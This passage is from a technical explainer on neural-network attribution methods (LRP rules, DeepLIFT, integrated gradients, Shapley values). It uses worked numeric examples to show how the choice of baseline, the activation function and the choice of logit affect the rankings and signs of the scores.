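The squared-weight rule avoids this, but it can assign relevance to an input that contributes nothing. If x1 in Row A were 0, it would still receive 90% of h1's relevance, because its squared weight is 9 and x2's is 1. The scores also depend on the inputs' units, as slopes do, whereas the basic rule's scores stay the same when an input is rescaled. The rule therefore makes sense for a table only after standardisation, when an input of 0 means an average value and not the absence of something.

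Alternatively, Samek and colleagues propose trying combinations of rules and keeping the best, if an objective measure of explanation quality exists for the task. For tabular data, that would require cases in which the correct ranking of the variables is already known.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Montavon and colleagues looked for a principle behind them and found one in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point r by a straight line:

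f(x) ≈ f(r) + sum of (slope for input i at r) · (x_i − r_i)

If f(r) = 0 at the reference point r, the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. Each term is an input's distance from its reference value times a slope. In their account, a good reference point removes whatever made the output positive and changes as little else as possible.

Searching for such a reference point for a whole network is slow and may fail, and the point found may not resemble any real input. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. An active ReLU neuron is exactly linear, so the linear approximation has no error there, and suitable reference points are easy to compute. In this framework, several LRP rules differ only in the reference point they use.

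For example, in Row A the neuron h2 receives x2 = 2 and x3 = 1 with weights 1 and −1, so its value is 1.

| Rule | Reference point (x2, x3) | h2 at that point | Passed to x2 | Passed to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Positive only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared weight | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

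The basic rule compares the row with inputs of zero. The epsilon rule compares it with a point only part of the way to zero, where h2 is still 0.5, and that 0.5 is the relevance that disappears. The positive-only rule compares it with the point reached by lowering x2 until the neuron switches off, leaving x3 unchanged. The squared-weight rule uses the nearest point at which the neuron switches off. Reaching that point requires raising x3 as well as lowering x2, so x3 receives a positive score.

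Samek and colleagues use this reading to argue against using the basic rule in complex networks. The rule's reference point is the origin, which is often far from the row being explained, and they think this brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. The epsilon and gamma rules have reference points closer to the row.

The theory treats a neuron's relevance as the neuron's value times a constant. This is exact at the output but only approximate in lower layers. Samek and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the supposed constant depends only weakly on the neurons below. They also note that the alpha-beta rule can be derived from the theory only when α = 1 and β = 0.

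A more practical limit is that each neuron has its own reference point. The positive-only rule compares x2 = 2 with 0 at h1 and with 1 at h2. The score of 3 for x2 is the sum of these two comparisons, and no single input row could serve as the baseline for both.

### DeepLIFT: differences from a chosen baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in 2017, and Koenen and Wright describe it as closely related to LRP. Like LRP, it works backwards layer by layer, but it divides the difference between the network's output for the row being scored and its output for a baseline row. The user chooses one baseline row for the whole network.

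Both rows first run forward through the network. Each step then gets a multiplier, which is the change in what comes out of the step per unit of change in what goes in. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For an activation function, the Rescale rule uses the actual change between the two rows:

multiplier = (neuron value in the row − in the baseline) / (total in the row − in the baseline)

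The multipliers combine along the paths through the network as slopes do under the chain rule. An input's score is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

Suppose the baseline for Row A is x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 2. The total of h1 is 2.5 in the baseline and 2.6 in Row A. The neuron is on in both, so its multiplier is 1. The total of h2 rises from −1 to 1, while its value rises only from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The scores are:

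x1: (0.2 − 0.5) · 3 · 1 = −0.9

x2: (2 − 1) · (1 · 1 + 1 · 0.5) = 1.5

x3: (1 − 2) · (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5

The scores add up to 1.1, the difference between the outputs, 3.6 and 2.5. The score for x3 is now positive because x3 lowers the output and Row A has less of it than the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives (0.6, 4, −1), the same as the basic LRP rule.

DeepLIFT scores the differences between two rows, so the biases cancel and the scores add up exactly to the difference in output. It can also give a nonzero score to an input whose neuron is off. When x3 is 3, h2 is off, and both the slope and the LRP score of x3 are zero. With Row A as the baseline, DeepLIFT gives x3 a score of −1, because the output fell by 1 when x3 rose from 1 to 3.

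RevealCancel, an alternative to Rescale, is meant for cases in which positive and negative contributions hide each other. It measures the effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative part, averages the two results, and then does the same for the negative part. For h2 in Row A with a baseline of zeros, the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −1. Adding the positive part first raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2. Adding it second raises the total from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. The average effect is 1.5 for the positive part and −0.5 for the negative part. The scores for the row become (0.6, 3.5, −0.5), and x1 again moves ahead of x3.

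Choosing a baseline remains the main difficulty. Koenen and Wright repeat others' advice to ask what the effect should be measured against, and they note that many users set the baseline to zeros. As in the wage model, zeros represent an average person only if the inputs are standardised.

A variant called DeepSHAP averages the DeepLIFT scores over many baseline rows. Koenen and Wright applied it to a network with 64 hidden neurons that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For the first day in the data, the network predicted 2,994 rentals. The scores added up to −1,416, which is this prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline days. Temperature was one of the influential variables because that day was about 8 °C and the average day was about 15 °C.

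### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, return to the problem of small denominators. They object that the existing remedies require users to tune ε, γ or α and β, or to mix rules, for each data set. Their rule removes the division by the neuron's total and divides by the number of inputs instead:

score of i = sum over neurons j of x_i·w_ij·(score of j) / (number of inputs)

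With x3 at 1.99, h2 has almost no score to pass back, so the large opposing scores from the basic rule do not arise. Division by a possibly small number remains only in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers.

Without the division, conservation holds only up to a factor. Nyiri and Gibaru consider this sufficient because the factor is the same for every input in a row. The guarantee is weak, because any scores with a non-zero sum can be rescaled to match the output. In Row A, if missing connections count as weights of zero, the scores are about (0.94, 4.32, −0.60), which add up to 4.66. Here x1 ranks ahead of x3 because contributions through h1, the neuron with the larger value, now count for more.

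The factor also varies between rows. Doubling every input in Row A doubles the output but multiplies the Relative LRP scores by eight. An average of these scores over a table would therefore depend mostly on the rows with large values unless the analyst first rescaled each row.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested Relative LRP on image classifiers. They kept only the highest-scoring inputs of each image, set the others to zero, and checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. In the cats-and-dogs test, accuracy was 98% on complete images. With 15% of the inputs kept, it was 81% for Relative LRP and 62% for the best of the older rules. Guessing would give about 50%, so the older rules had preserved little of the information needed to classify the images. In a deep network with skip connections, the epsilon rule produced numbers too large for the computer to represent unless ε was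 greater than 1, and it gave poor results with ε that large.

The comparison somewhat favoured the new rule. It was compared with single rules at fixed settings, such as γ = 0.25, although Nyiri and Gibaru themselves observe that users normally combine rules to get the best results. The tests also measured whether the top-scoring inputs were enough for a correct classification, not whether each input received the right share of the relevance.

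When they ranked inputs by relevance from most positive to most negative, accuracy on the handwritten digits fell as the share of inputs kept grew from about 20% to 80%. They concluded that inputs with negative scores also matter to the decision. When they ranked by absolute size instead, the top 5% of pixels were enough for more than 98% accuracy on every digit.

None of these tests used tabular data, and the procedure would not transfer directly to it. Black is a common pixel value in images, but setting 85% of a table's columns to zero can create a case unlike any in the data.

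## Do the two kinds of score measure the same thing?

In Row A of the example network, where the output is 3.6, the slopes and the basic LRP scores put the inputs in different orders:

| Input | Value | Slope | Basic LRP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Order by size | | x1, x2, x3 | x2, x3, x1 |

The slopes show which input would change the prediction most if it moved slightly, while the LRP scores show how much of the 3.6 is due to each input having its present value instead of zero. The network reacts strongly to x1, but x1 is very small in Row A, so it ranks first by slope and last by LRP score.

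*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The slopes were large on the empty street, because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter". The LRP scores were high only on scooter-like structures already in the picture. The paper also reports that altering the top-ranked regions of many images lowered the classifier's score faster when the regions were ranked by LRP than when they were ranked by slope, and it concludes that LRP gives better explanations. But the test removes things that are present, which is close to what LRP is meant to measure, so it is weak evidence of how well slopes serve their own purpose.

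### Why basic LRP equals slope times input

Each LRP score in the table is the slope multiplied by the input's value. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) and *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) both proved that this holds for any ReLU network. The proof goes backwards through the layers and shows that every neuron's relevance equals its value times the slope of the output with respect to that neuron.

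1. The output's relevance is its own value, and its slope with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds at the output.
2. Suppose the claim holds for a layer. A neuron j with value a_j then has relevance a_j·s_j, where s_j is the slope of the output with respect to a_j. The basic rule passes this amount to input i: (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·a_j·s_j = x_i·w_ij·(a_j / z_j)·s_j
3. With ReLU, a_j equals the total z_j if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. The ratio a_j/z_j is therefore 1 or 0, which is also the slope of ReLU.
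4. The product w_ij·(a_j/z_j)·s_j is thus what the chain rule gives for the path through neuron j. Adding up all the neurons that i feeds gives x_i times the slope for x_i. The claim holds one layer further down, and by repetition it holds at the inputs.

The equality fails if the software leaves the bias out of the total z_j in the denominator or redistributes the bias's share over the inputs.

Analysts can therefore get basic LRP scores for a ReLU network without LRP software, by multiplying the gradient by the input. This also avoids dividing by small totals, although such division does little harm there because the relevance being divided shrinks with the total, so their ratio stays equal to a slope.

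Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, and they criticise LRP for violating this. Given the equality, basic LRP meets the requirement in ReLU networks, except at the exact points where a neuron switches, because slopes depend only on the function that the network computes. The objection still applies to LRP rules that do not reduce to slopes.

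### Where the equality breaks

Ancona and colleagues worked out what happens with other activation functions. For an activation g, basic LRP follows the chain rule but replaces the slope of g with the ratio g(z)/z. The two can be far apart:

| Activation | Total z | Slope of g | Ratio g(z)/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 70 |

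For tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is reasonable to use but is not the gradient. Sigmoid and softplus are not zero at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large when z is close to 0. Ancona and colleagues found that, with these functions, LRP scores were concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful attributions.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the equality for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. It holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small constant instead of zeroing them, but not for a ReLU capped at 6, because at a total of 8 the slope is 0 and the ratio is 6/8.

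LRP is not equivalent to gradient times input in general, because the other LRP rules can give different scores even with ReLU. The gamma, alpha-beta and squared-weight rules all gave different scores for Row A, and the epsilon rule also gives different scores unless ε is negligible.

### The baseline hidden in the multiplication

Where the equality holds, the two kinds of score differ only by a factor of the input's value. If all inputs in a data row have the same size, both kinds of score rank them in the same order. If an input is zero, its relevance score is zero no matter how steep the slope is.

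This matters for yes/no columns. Suppose a credit model subtracts 2 from an applicant's logit for a past default. If the column is "has defaulted", an applicant with a clean record has the value 0 and a score of 0. If the column is "has never defaulted", the same applicant has the value 1 and a score of 2. Adjusting the bias makes the two versions' predictions identical.

Multiplying by x_i is the same as multiplying by x_i − 0, so gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero for every input. Ancona and colleagues defend this choice because many networks give an output near zero when all inputs are zero, but they call it arbitrary. Koenen and Wright add that a row of zeros may lie outside the data, as it would in a table with a column for adult height.

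Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, makes the baseline explicit:

score of x_i = (x_i − baseline value of x_i) · average slope for x_i on the straight line from the baseline to the row

Adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change in the output, so the scores sum to the output for the row minus the output for the baseline. In practice, the software averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line.

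Suppose x1's baseline in Row A is 1 instead of 0, while x2 and x3 keep their baselines of 0. The output at this baseline is 3. Along the line to Row A, the total of h1 falls from 3 to 2.6 and the total of h2 rises from 0 to 1. Both neurons are on all the way, so the slopes stay at 3, 2 and −1:

x1: (0.2 − 1) · 3 = −2.4

x2: (2 − 0) · 2 = 4

x3: (1 − 0) · (−1) = −1

The scores sum to 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. The variable x1 has moved from last place to second and its score has changed sign, although the network, the row and the slopes are unchanged.

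*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the input's distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Whatever baseline is chosen, an input equal to it therefore scores zero, even if it matters to the network's output.

There is no agreed way to choose a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list a row of zeros, the average row and rows drawn from the training data as common choices. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. For a two-class logit, this is a case where the network gives both classes about equal probability. For a regression that predicts wages, it would be a worker with a predicted wage near zero, but the average worker is usually a more useful comparison. Koenen and Wright found in simulated data that a variable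 that was highly relevant under one baseline could be irrelevant under another.

### Shifting the data

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests the dependence on zero. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The adjusted network had the same weights and predictions as the original. The slopes gave identical pictures for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones.

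The same thing happens if we record x1 in the example network as its distance from 1. Row A then has the value −0.8 instead of 0.2, and the first neuron needs a bias of 3 to give the same result:

h1 = ReLU(3·(−0.8) + 2 + 3) = 2.6

The slope for x1 is still 3, so its basic LRP score is 3·(−0.8) = −2.4. Integrated gradients gave the same score with a baseline of 1. Moving a column's zero is equivalent to moving the baseline, so an analyst who standardises a column has in effect chosen its mean as the baseline.

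Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. Using a hand-drawn cat, they computed a shift that made gradient times input produce a chosen picture for a particular digit. They conclude that methods which respond to such shifts are unreliable. That seems too strong for contributions, because a contribution is always measured against a reference, and a different reference should give a different answer. The danger is that the reference changes without anyone noticing.

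The problem disappears when the baseline shifts with the data. In the digit experiment, integrated gradients gave identical pictures when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, since that value also fell by 1. This baseline failed when the researchers shifted pixels by different amounts in a checkerboard pattern, because a single value cannot match several different shifts. In a table, each column can have its own baseline, such as its mean, which shifts with the column.

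### Curvature and the biases

Gradient times input uses the slope at the row itself, while integrated gradients averages the slopes along the path from a baseline, here zero, to the row. The two differ when the function is curved. For f(x) = x², the slope is 2x, so gradient times input gives 2x². This is twice the input's contribution relative to zero, which must be the whole output, x², because there is only one input and f(0) = 0.

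A small ReLU network with biases shows where the excess comes from:

f = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

This function equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and connects those points with straight lines. At x = 2.5, the hidden neurons have the values 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 2.5 + 3 + 1 = 6.5. The slope is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so basic LRP gives x a score of 12.5. This exceeds the output by 6 because the biases, −1 and −2, are each multiplied by 2 and contribute −6. With more, shorter line segments, the score approaches 2x² and the biases' contribution approaches −x². Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives x a score of 6.5.

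The error can change a ranking. For f = x1² + 6·x2 in a row with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the inputs contribute 4 and 6 relative to zero, but their gradient times input scores are 8 and 6, which puts x1 ahead of x2. For functions that level off, gradient times input is too small. For √x, it is half of the input's contribution.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) generalizes this result. If multiplying all inputs by a positive number c multiplies the output by c to the power k, with k at least 1, then integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by k. For x², k is 2. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so the two methods agree exactly. Hesse and colleagues therefore propose training networks without biases, and report only a minor loss of accuracy in two applications. The restriction could reduce accuracy more on tabular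 data. With a single input, such a network can represent only two straight lines that meet at zero, which fit x² poorly.

Thresholds produce a more abrupt error. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). When x is just below 10, gradient times input is zero. When x is just above 10, the score jumps to slightly more than 10 and the bias gets −10, although the output has barely moved from zero. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give x only the amount by which it exceeds 10.

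For every ReLU network, the scores and the biases' part add up exactly, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*:

output = sum of (slope for x_i · x_i) + sum of (slope for each bias · that bias)

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, arranges the same quantities in a table with one row per class, one column per input and one extra column for the combined biases. The extra column provides a check on a ranking. If the biases' part is large compared with the output, the basic LRP scores poorly explain how the output was reached from zero. A plain intercept, as in a linear model, can also make this part large, so a large value is a reason to compare the ranking with integrated gradients, not proof of an error.

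Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that one score per input cannot in general meet two requirements they set. The scores must stay constant within a region where the network is linear, as slopes do, and the output must be recoverable from the scores and the inputs. A linear function of n inputs has n slopes and a constant, so n scores that describe only the slopes leave out the constant.

They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. These are the scores at three points in the upper region, with a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients:

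| Point | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

The change in order is correct for contributions measured from zero. x2 contributed more than x1 between 0 and 1, and that interval is two thirds of the distance from 0 to 1.5 but only a quarter of the distance from 0 to 4. Srinivas and Fleuret find the change counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x1 at all three points.

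### A blind spot that both share

Relevance scores that add up to the output can still be zero for an important input. In the row x1 = 0.2, x2 = 2, x3 = 3, the output is 2.6, and both the slope and the basic LRP score of x3 are zero because the second neuron is off. Yet setting x3 to 0 would switch that neuron on and raise the output by 2, to 4.6.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros also gives x3 a score of zero. Along the line from zero to the row, x3 is larger than x2, so the neuron stays off and the slope for x3 is zero. Hesse and colleagues showed that integrated gradients from zeros agrees with gradient times input for any ReLU network without biases.

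Shapley values do detect the effect. They start with all inputs at the baseline, switch them to the row's values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With a baseline of zeros, the second neuron responds as follows:

| Order | Change when x2 switches | Change when x3 switches |
|---|---|---|
| x2 before x3 | 2 | −2 |
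| x3 before x2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | −1 |

The first neuron adds 0.6 for x1 and 2 for x2 in every order. The Shapley values are therefore 0.6, 3 and −1, which also sum to 2.6.

A simpler approach is to set one input at a time to zero and record the difference. This is a sensitivity score with a large step, and it also detects x3:

| Score for the row (0.2, 2, 3) | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
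| Slope | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Basic LRP | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Output minus output with the input at zero | 0.6 | 2 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value from zeros | 0.6 | 3 | −1 | 2.6 |

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter when they can replace each other. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a network whose output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, and the slope of the output with respect to each input is also zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, both computed with a baseline of zeros, give each input a score of 0.5.

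Whether Shapley values are better than integrated gradients where the two disagree is debatable. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, for a baseline of zeros and a row with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the row. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the output rises only once both inputs have switched from their baseline values to their row values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between the two somewhat subjective. The x3 case has the same structure, since ReLU(x2 − x3) equals x2 minus the smaller of x2 and x3.

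Shapley values are better for finding inputs that lower a prediction, but they take more computation. With one baseline, an exact calculation needs the network's output for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs, which is 8 for 3 inputs and about a million for 20. Many of these combinations may also be unlike any case in the training data.

No set of scores with one number per input can fully describe this row. Setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 2, setting x3 to zero raises it by 2, and setting both to zero lowers it by 2. To match the separate changes, x2 would need a score of 2 and x3 a score of −2, but these sum to 0, not the 2 needed to match the joint change. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods they studied, including basic LRP and integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing every group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

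## Can the plus or minus sign of a score be trusted?

People often read the sign of a contribution as if it were the sign of a slope. A positive slope means that raising the input slightly would raise the output, whereas a positive contribution means that the input's current value pushes the output above its level at the baseline.

For gradient times input, and therefore for basic LRP in a ReLU network, the usual rule for multiplying signs connects the two:

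sign of the score = sign of the slope · sign of the input's value

Suppose x3 in Row A changes from 1 to −1. The second hidden neuron rises from 1 to 3 and the output from 3.6 to 5.6. The slope for x3 is still −1, so raising x3 would lower the output in both rows, but its relevance score changes from −1 to +1. The new score is positive because x3 is now below the implied baseline of zero, which makes the output higher than it would be if x3 were zero.

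Standardised columns have negative values in about half of their rows, so a contribution and its coefficient often have opposite signs. In the wage model, the coefficient for education is positive, but the first person's 8 years of education contributed −0.275 relative to the average. Reading that minus sign as the direction of the effect would wrongly suggest that less schooling raises the predicted wage.

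*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that a Shapley value does not show people who want to reverse an unfavourable decision whether to raise or lower an input. The method therefore computes a separate direction for each input by comparing the person's value with the values in counterfactuals, which are versions of the case with the desired outcome. The direction is "up" if the person's value is lower than the counterfactual values and "down" if it is higher.

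If the baseline is known, dividing a contribution by the input's difference from the baseline converts it back into a slope. For education, −0.275 divided by about −5 years is 0.055, the original coefficient. With integrated gradients, the result is the average slope between the baseline and the row, which may have a different sign from the slope at the row.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) used house prices to check how often normalised scores for pairs of houses had the expected sign. Floor area and building grade should raise the price, traffic noise should lower it, and a variable with the same value in both houses should score zero. Shapley values computed by comparing one house directly with another matched these expectations most often for all three variables. Because the expectations are about the housing market, a mismatch could come from the fitted model as well as from the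 attribution method.

### What removes or reverses a sign

Several common steps change signs, as these examples from Row A show:

| Step | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring the slope of x3 | −1 | 1 |
| Taking the absolute relevance of x3 | −1 | 1 |
| Using the positive-only rule for x3 | −1 | 0 |
| Using the squared-weight rule for x3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Moving the baseline of x1 from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
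| Averaging the relevance of x3 over rows with x3 = 1 and x3 = −1 | −1 and 1 | 0 |

Squaring scores or taking their absolute values does no harm if the analyst also keeps the signed scores. The effect of LRP rules that pass on only positive shares is harder to undo. If every layer uses such a rule, every nonzero score has the same sign as the output. A network that predicts a standardised outcome gives a negative output for about half the cases, and in those cases no input would get a positive score. Higgs and colleagues advise against the positive-only rule when the sign of a regression output matters.

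Averaging over rows affects the sign of a slope and the sign of a contribution differently. For x3 in the table, the slope is −1 in both rows, so the average slope has the correct sign, but the average contribution is zero. For f = x² in rows with x = 2 and x = −2, the slopes are 4 and −4 and average to zero, while the contributions relative to zero are 4 in both rows. In a linear model, the contribution b·(x − mean) averages to zero over the table for every variable, however important.

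*φ-Table* reports importance and direction in separate columns. The direction comes from a regression coefficient with an interval around it. If the interval includes zero, or the coefficient is unstable when the data are resampled, the table marks the direction as ambiguous, even for a highly ranked variable.

A method can also find the right inputs but get their signs wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested DeepSHAP, the averaged version of DeepLIFT, on synthetic images in which the contributing features were known. DeepSHAP located them well when the test ignored signs, but failed when the test used only positive or only negative contributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for features inside language models with the measured effects of changing those features. Scores for single cases kept their advantage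 over global scores in predicting the direction of an effect, but not its importance. Neither test used tabular data, but both suggest that a good ranking by size is weak evidence that the signs are correct.

### Which output a classifier's signs refer to

Many classifiers have one logit for each class. With logits a for "yes" and b for "no", the probability of "yes" is:

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

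The probability depends only on the difference a − b, so adding the same amount t to both logits leaves every probability unchanged. This remains true when t is a function of the inputs, but t then changes the slopes of both logits.

Suppose the output of the example network is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is always zero. Adding 2·x3 to both takes only two more hidden neurons, because x3 = ReLU(x3) − ReLU(−x3). The results for Row A are:

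| | Original network | After adding 2·x3 to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "yes" | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Logit for "no" | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Relevance of x3 for the "yes" logit | −1 | 1 |
| Relevance of x3 for the difference | −1 | −1 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every possible row, but x3 appears to count against "yes" in one and for it in the other. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out this problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), where they called the logit of a single class and its slopes "meaningless on their own".

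Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on a large image classifier. They added ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of a late layer to every logit. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, then highlighted the top-left corner when used to locate a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them did not change. Lerma and Lucas say the argument extends easily to LRP and DeepLIFT.

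They altered the network on purpose, but they think the problem could also arise unintentionally. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not push t in any direction. A penalty on large weights would discourage an unnecessary t, but training might not remove it completely.

Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids the problem because t appears in both and cancels. For LRP, the analyst can replace the two output neurons with a single neuron whose weights and bias are the differences between theirs. Many two-class networks have only one output logit, which already represents this difference. With more than two classes, the analyst can subtract the logit of another chosen class, to explain why one class scored higher than the other, or subtract the average of all the logits.

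Explaining the probability also removes t. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability, and with few exceptions the results looked about the same. This is expected because the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, and p is the same for all inputs in a row.

With two classes, the slope of the probability always has the same sign as the slope of the logit difference, because the probability rises with the logit difference. The sign of a contribution, however, can differ between the two scales. Suppose the logit difference is 1 + x and the background data contain equal numbers of rows with x = −3 and x = 3. Their average logit is 1 and their average probability is 0.55. A new row with x = −0.5 has a logit of 0.5, which is below average, but a probability of 0.62, which is above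 average. Because x is the only input, its Shapley value is the full difference from the average, which is −0.5 on the logit scale and +0.07 on the probability scale.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* traces this reversal to uncertainty. When the model leans towards "yes" on average, learning that an input has an ordinary value rules out extreme cases and raises the expected probability, even if the expected logit does not change. A report should therefore state the scale used to compute the contributions.

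### A forecast with known slopes

Higgs and colleagues could check signs against an independent answer because they trained a network to imitate known equations. The Lorenz-63 system is a simple model of convection in a fluid. Its three variables change at these rates:

rate of x = 10·(y − x)

rate of y = x·(28 − z) − y

rate of z = x·y − (8/3)·z

The system is chaotic, so in some states a tiny change in the inputs soon leads to a very different path. The network took the values of x, y and z and predicted their values 0.25 time units later. It had three hidden ReLU layers with 128, 64 and 64 neurons, and explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

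The equations also give the true slope of each future value with respect to each present value, without using the network. From these slopes, Higgs and colleagues built a reference for each of three families of methods:

- For the plain gradient, the reference is the true slope.
- For gradient times input and LRP, it is the true slope times the present value.
- For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the true slope averaged along the path from a baseline, times the distance from that baseline.

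They compared seven methods with these references at 500 states. Each state has nine scores, one for each pairing of the three inputs with the three outputs. Sign agreement is the share of scores with the same sign as the reference, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values. Dominant-variable accuracy is how often the method and the reference rank the same input first. Mean rank correlation compares the order of the three inputs at each state, and magnitude correlation compares the absolute values of all the scores together.

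Every family scored highest against its own reference. The contrast was much sharper for sizes than for signs:

| | Matching reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation, without the positive-only rule | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The sign agreement of 0.65–0.76 should be compared with the roughly 0.5 that guessing would give. Higgs and colleagues attribute the agreement to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the sign of each slope, so all three references share it. The equations do fix the slope at any given state, but multiplying that slope by a negative present value reverses its sign, as it did for x3.

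The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so over a long run x and y are each negative about half the time. In the original units, z stays positive. The slope and the slope times the present value should therefore have the same sign in about half the cases for x, half for y and all for z, which averages to two thirds. If the present values are standardised, z is also negative in many states, and the expected agreement falls to about one half. Multiplying by the present value should therefore produce partial agreement by itself.

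The correlations between the signed scores of the gradient family and those of the gradient-times-input family were between −0.08 and 0.02, although the correlations between their unsigned sizes reached 0.35. This would be hard to explain if their signs mostly matched.

The signed correlation between gradient times input and LRP also depended on the LRP rule. It was 0.95 under the epsilon and gamma rules, but only 0.68 when the positive-only rule replaced the epsilon rule in a single layer.

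Accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate scores. For six of the seven methods, scores were closest to their matching references in the unstable states, where the network's forecasts were worse. Errors grow slowly in the stable states, so a network can forecast well there with the wrong slopes. Attributions are easier to check in this case because it has only three inputs and exact equations, but even here a very low prediction error did not show that the signs matched the physics.

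### Contributions cannot settle the direction of an effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general limit on what analysts can infer from contributions. It concerns methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output for the row minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if there are many baseline rows.
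- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, the scores for the model are the sums of the scores for those functions.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. A one-input example shows why they do not reveal the direction of an effect. These two functions are both zero at x = 0:

g1 = x / 2

g2 = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

| | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 2 | 1 | 1 |
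| Contribution of x relative to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at x = 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Output at x = 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

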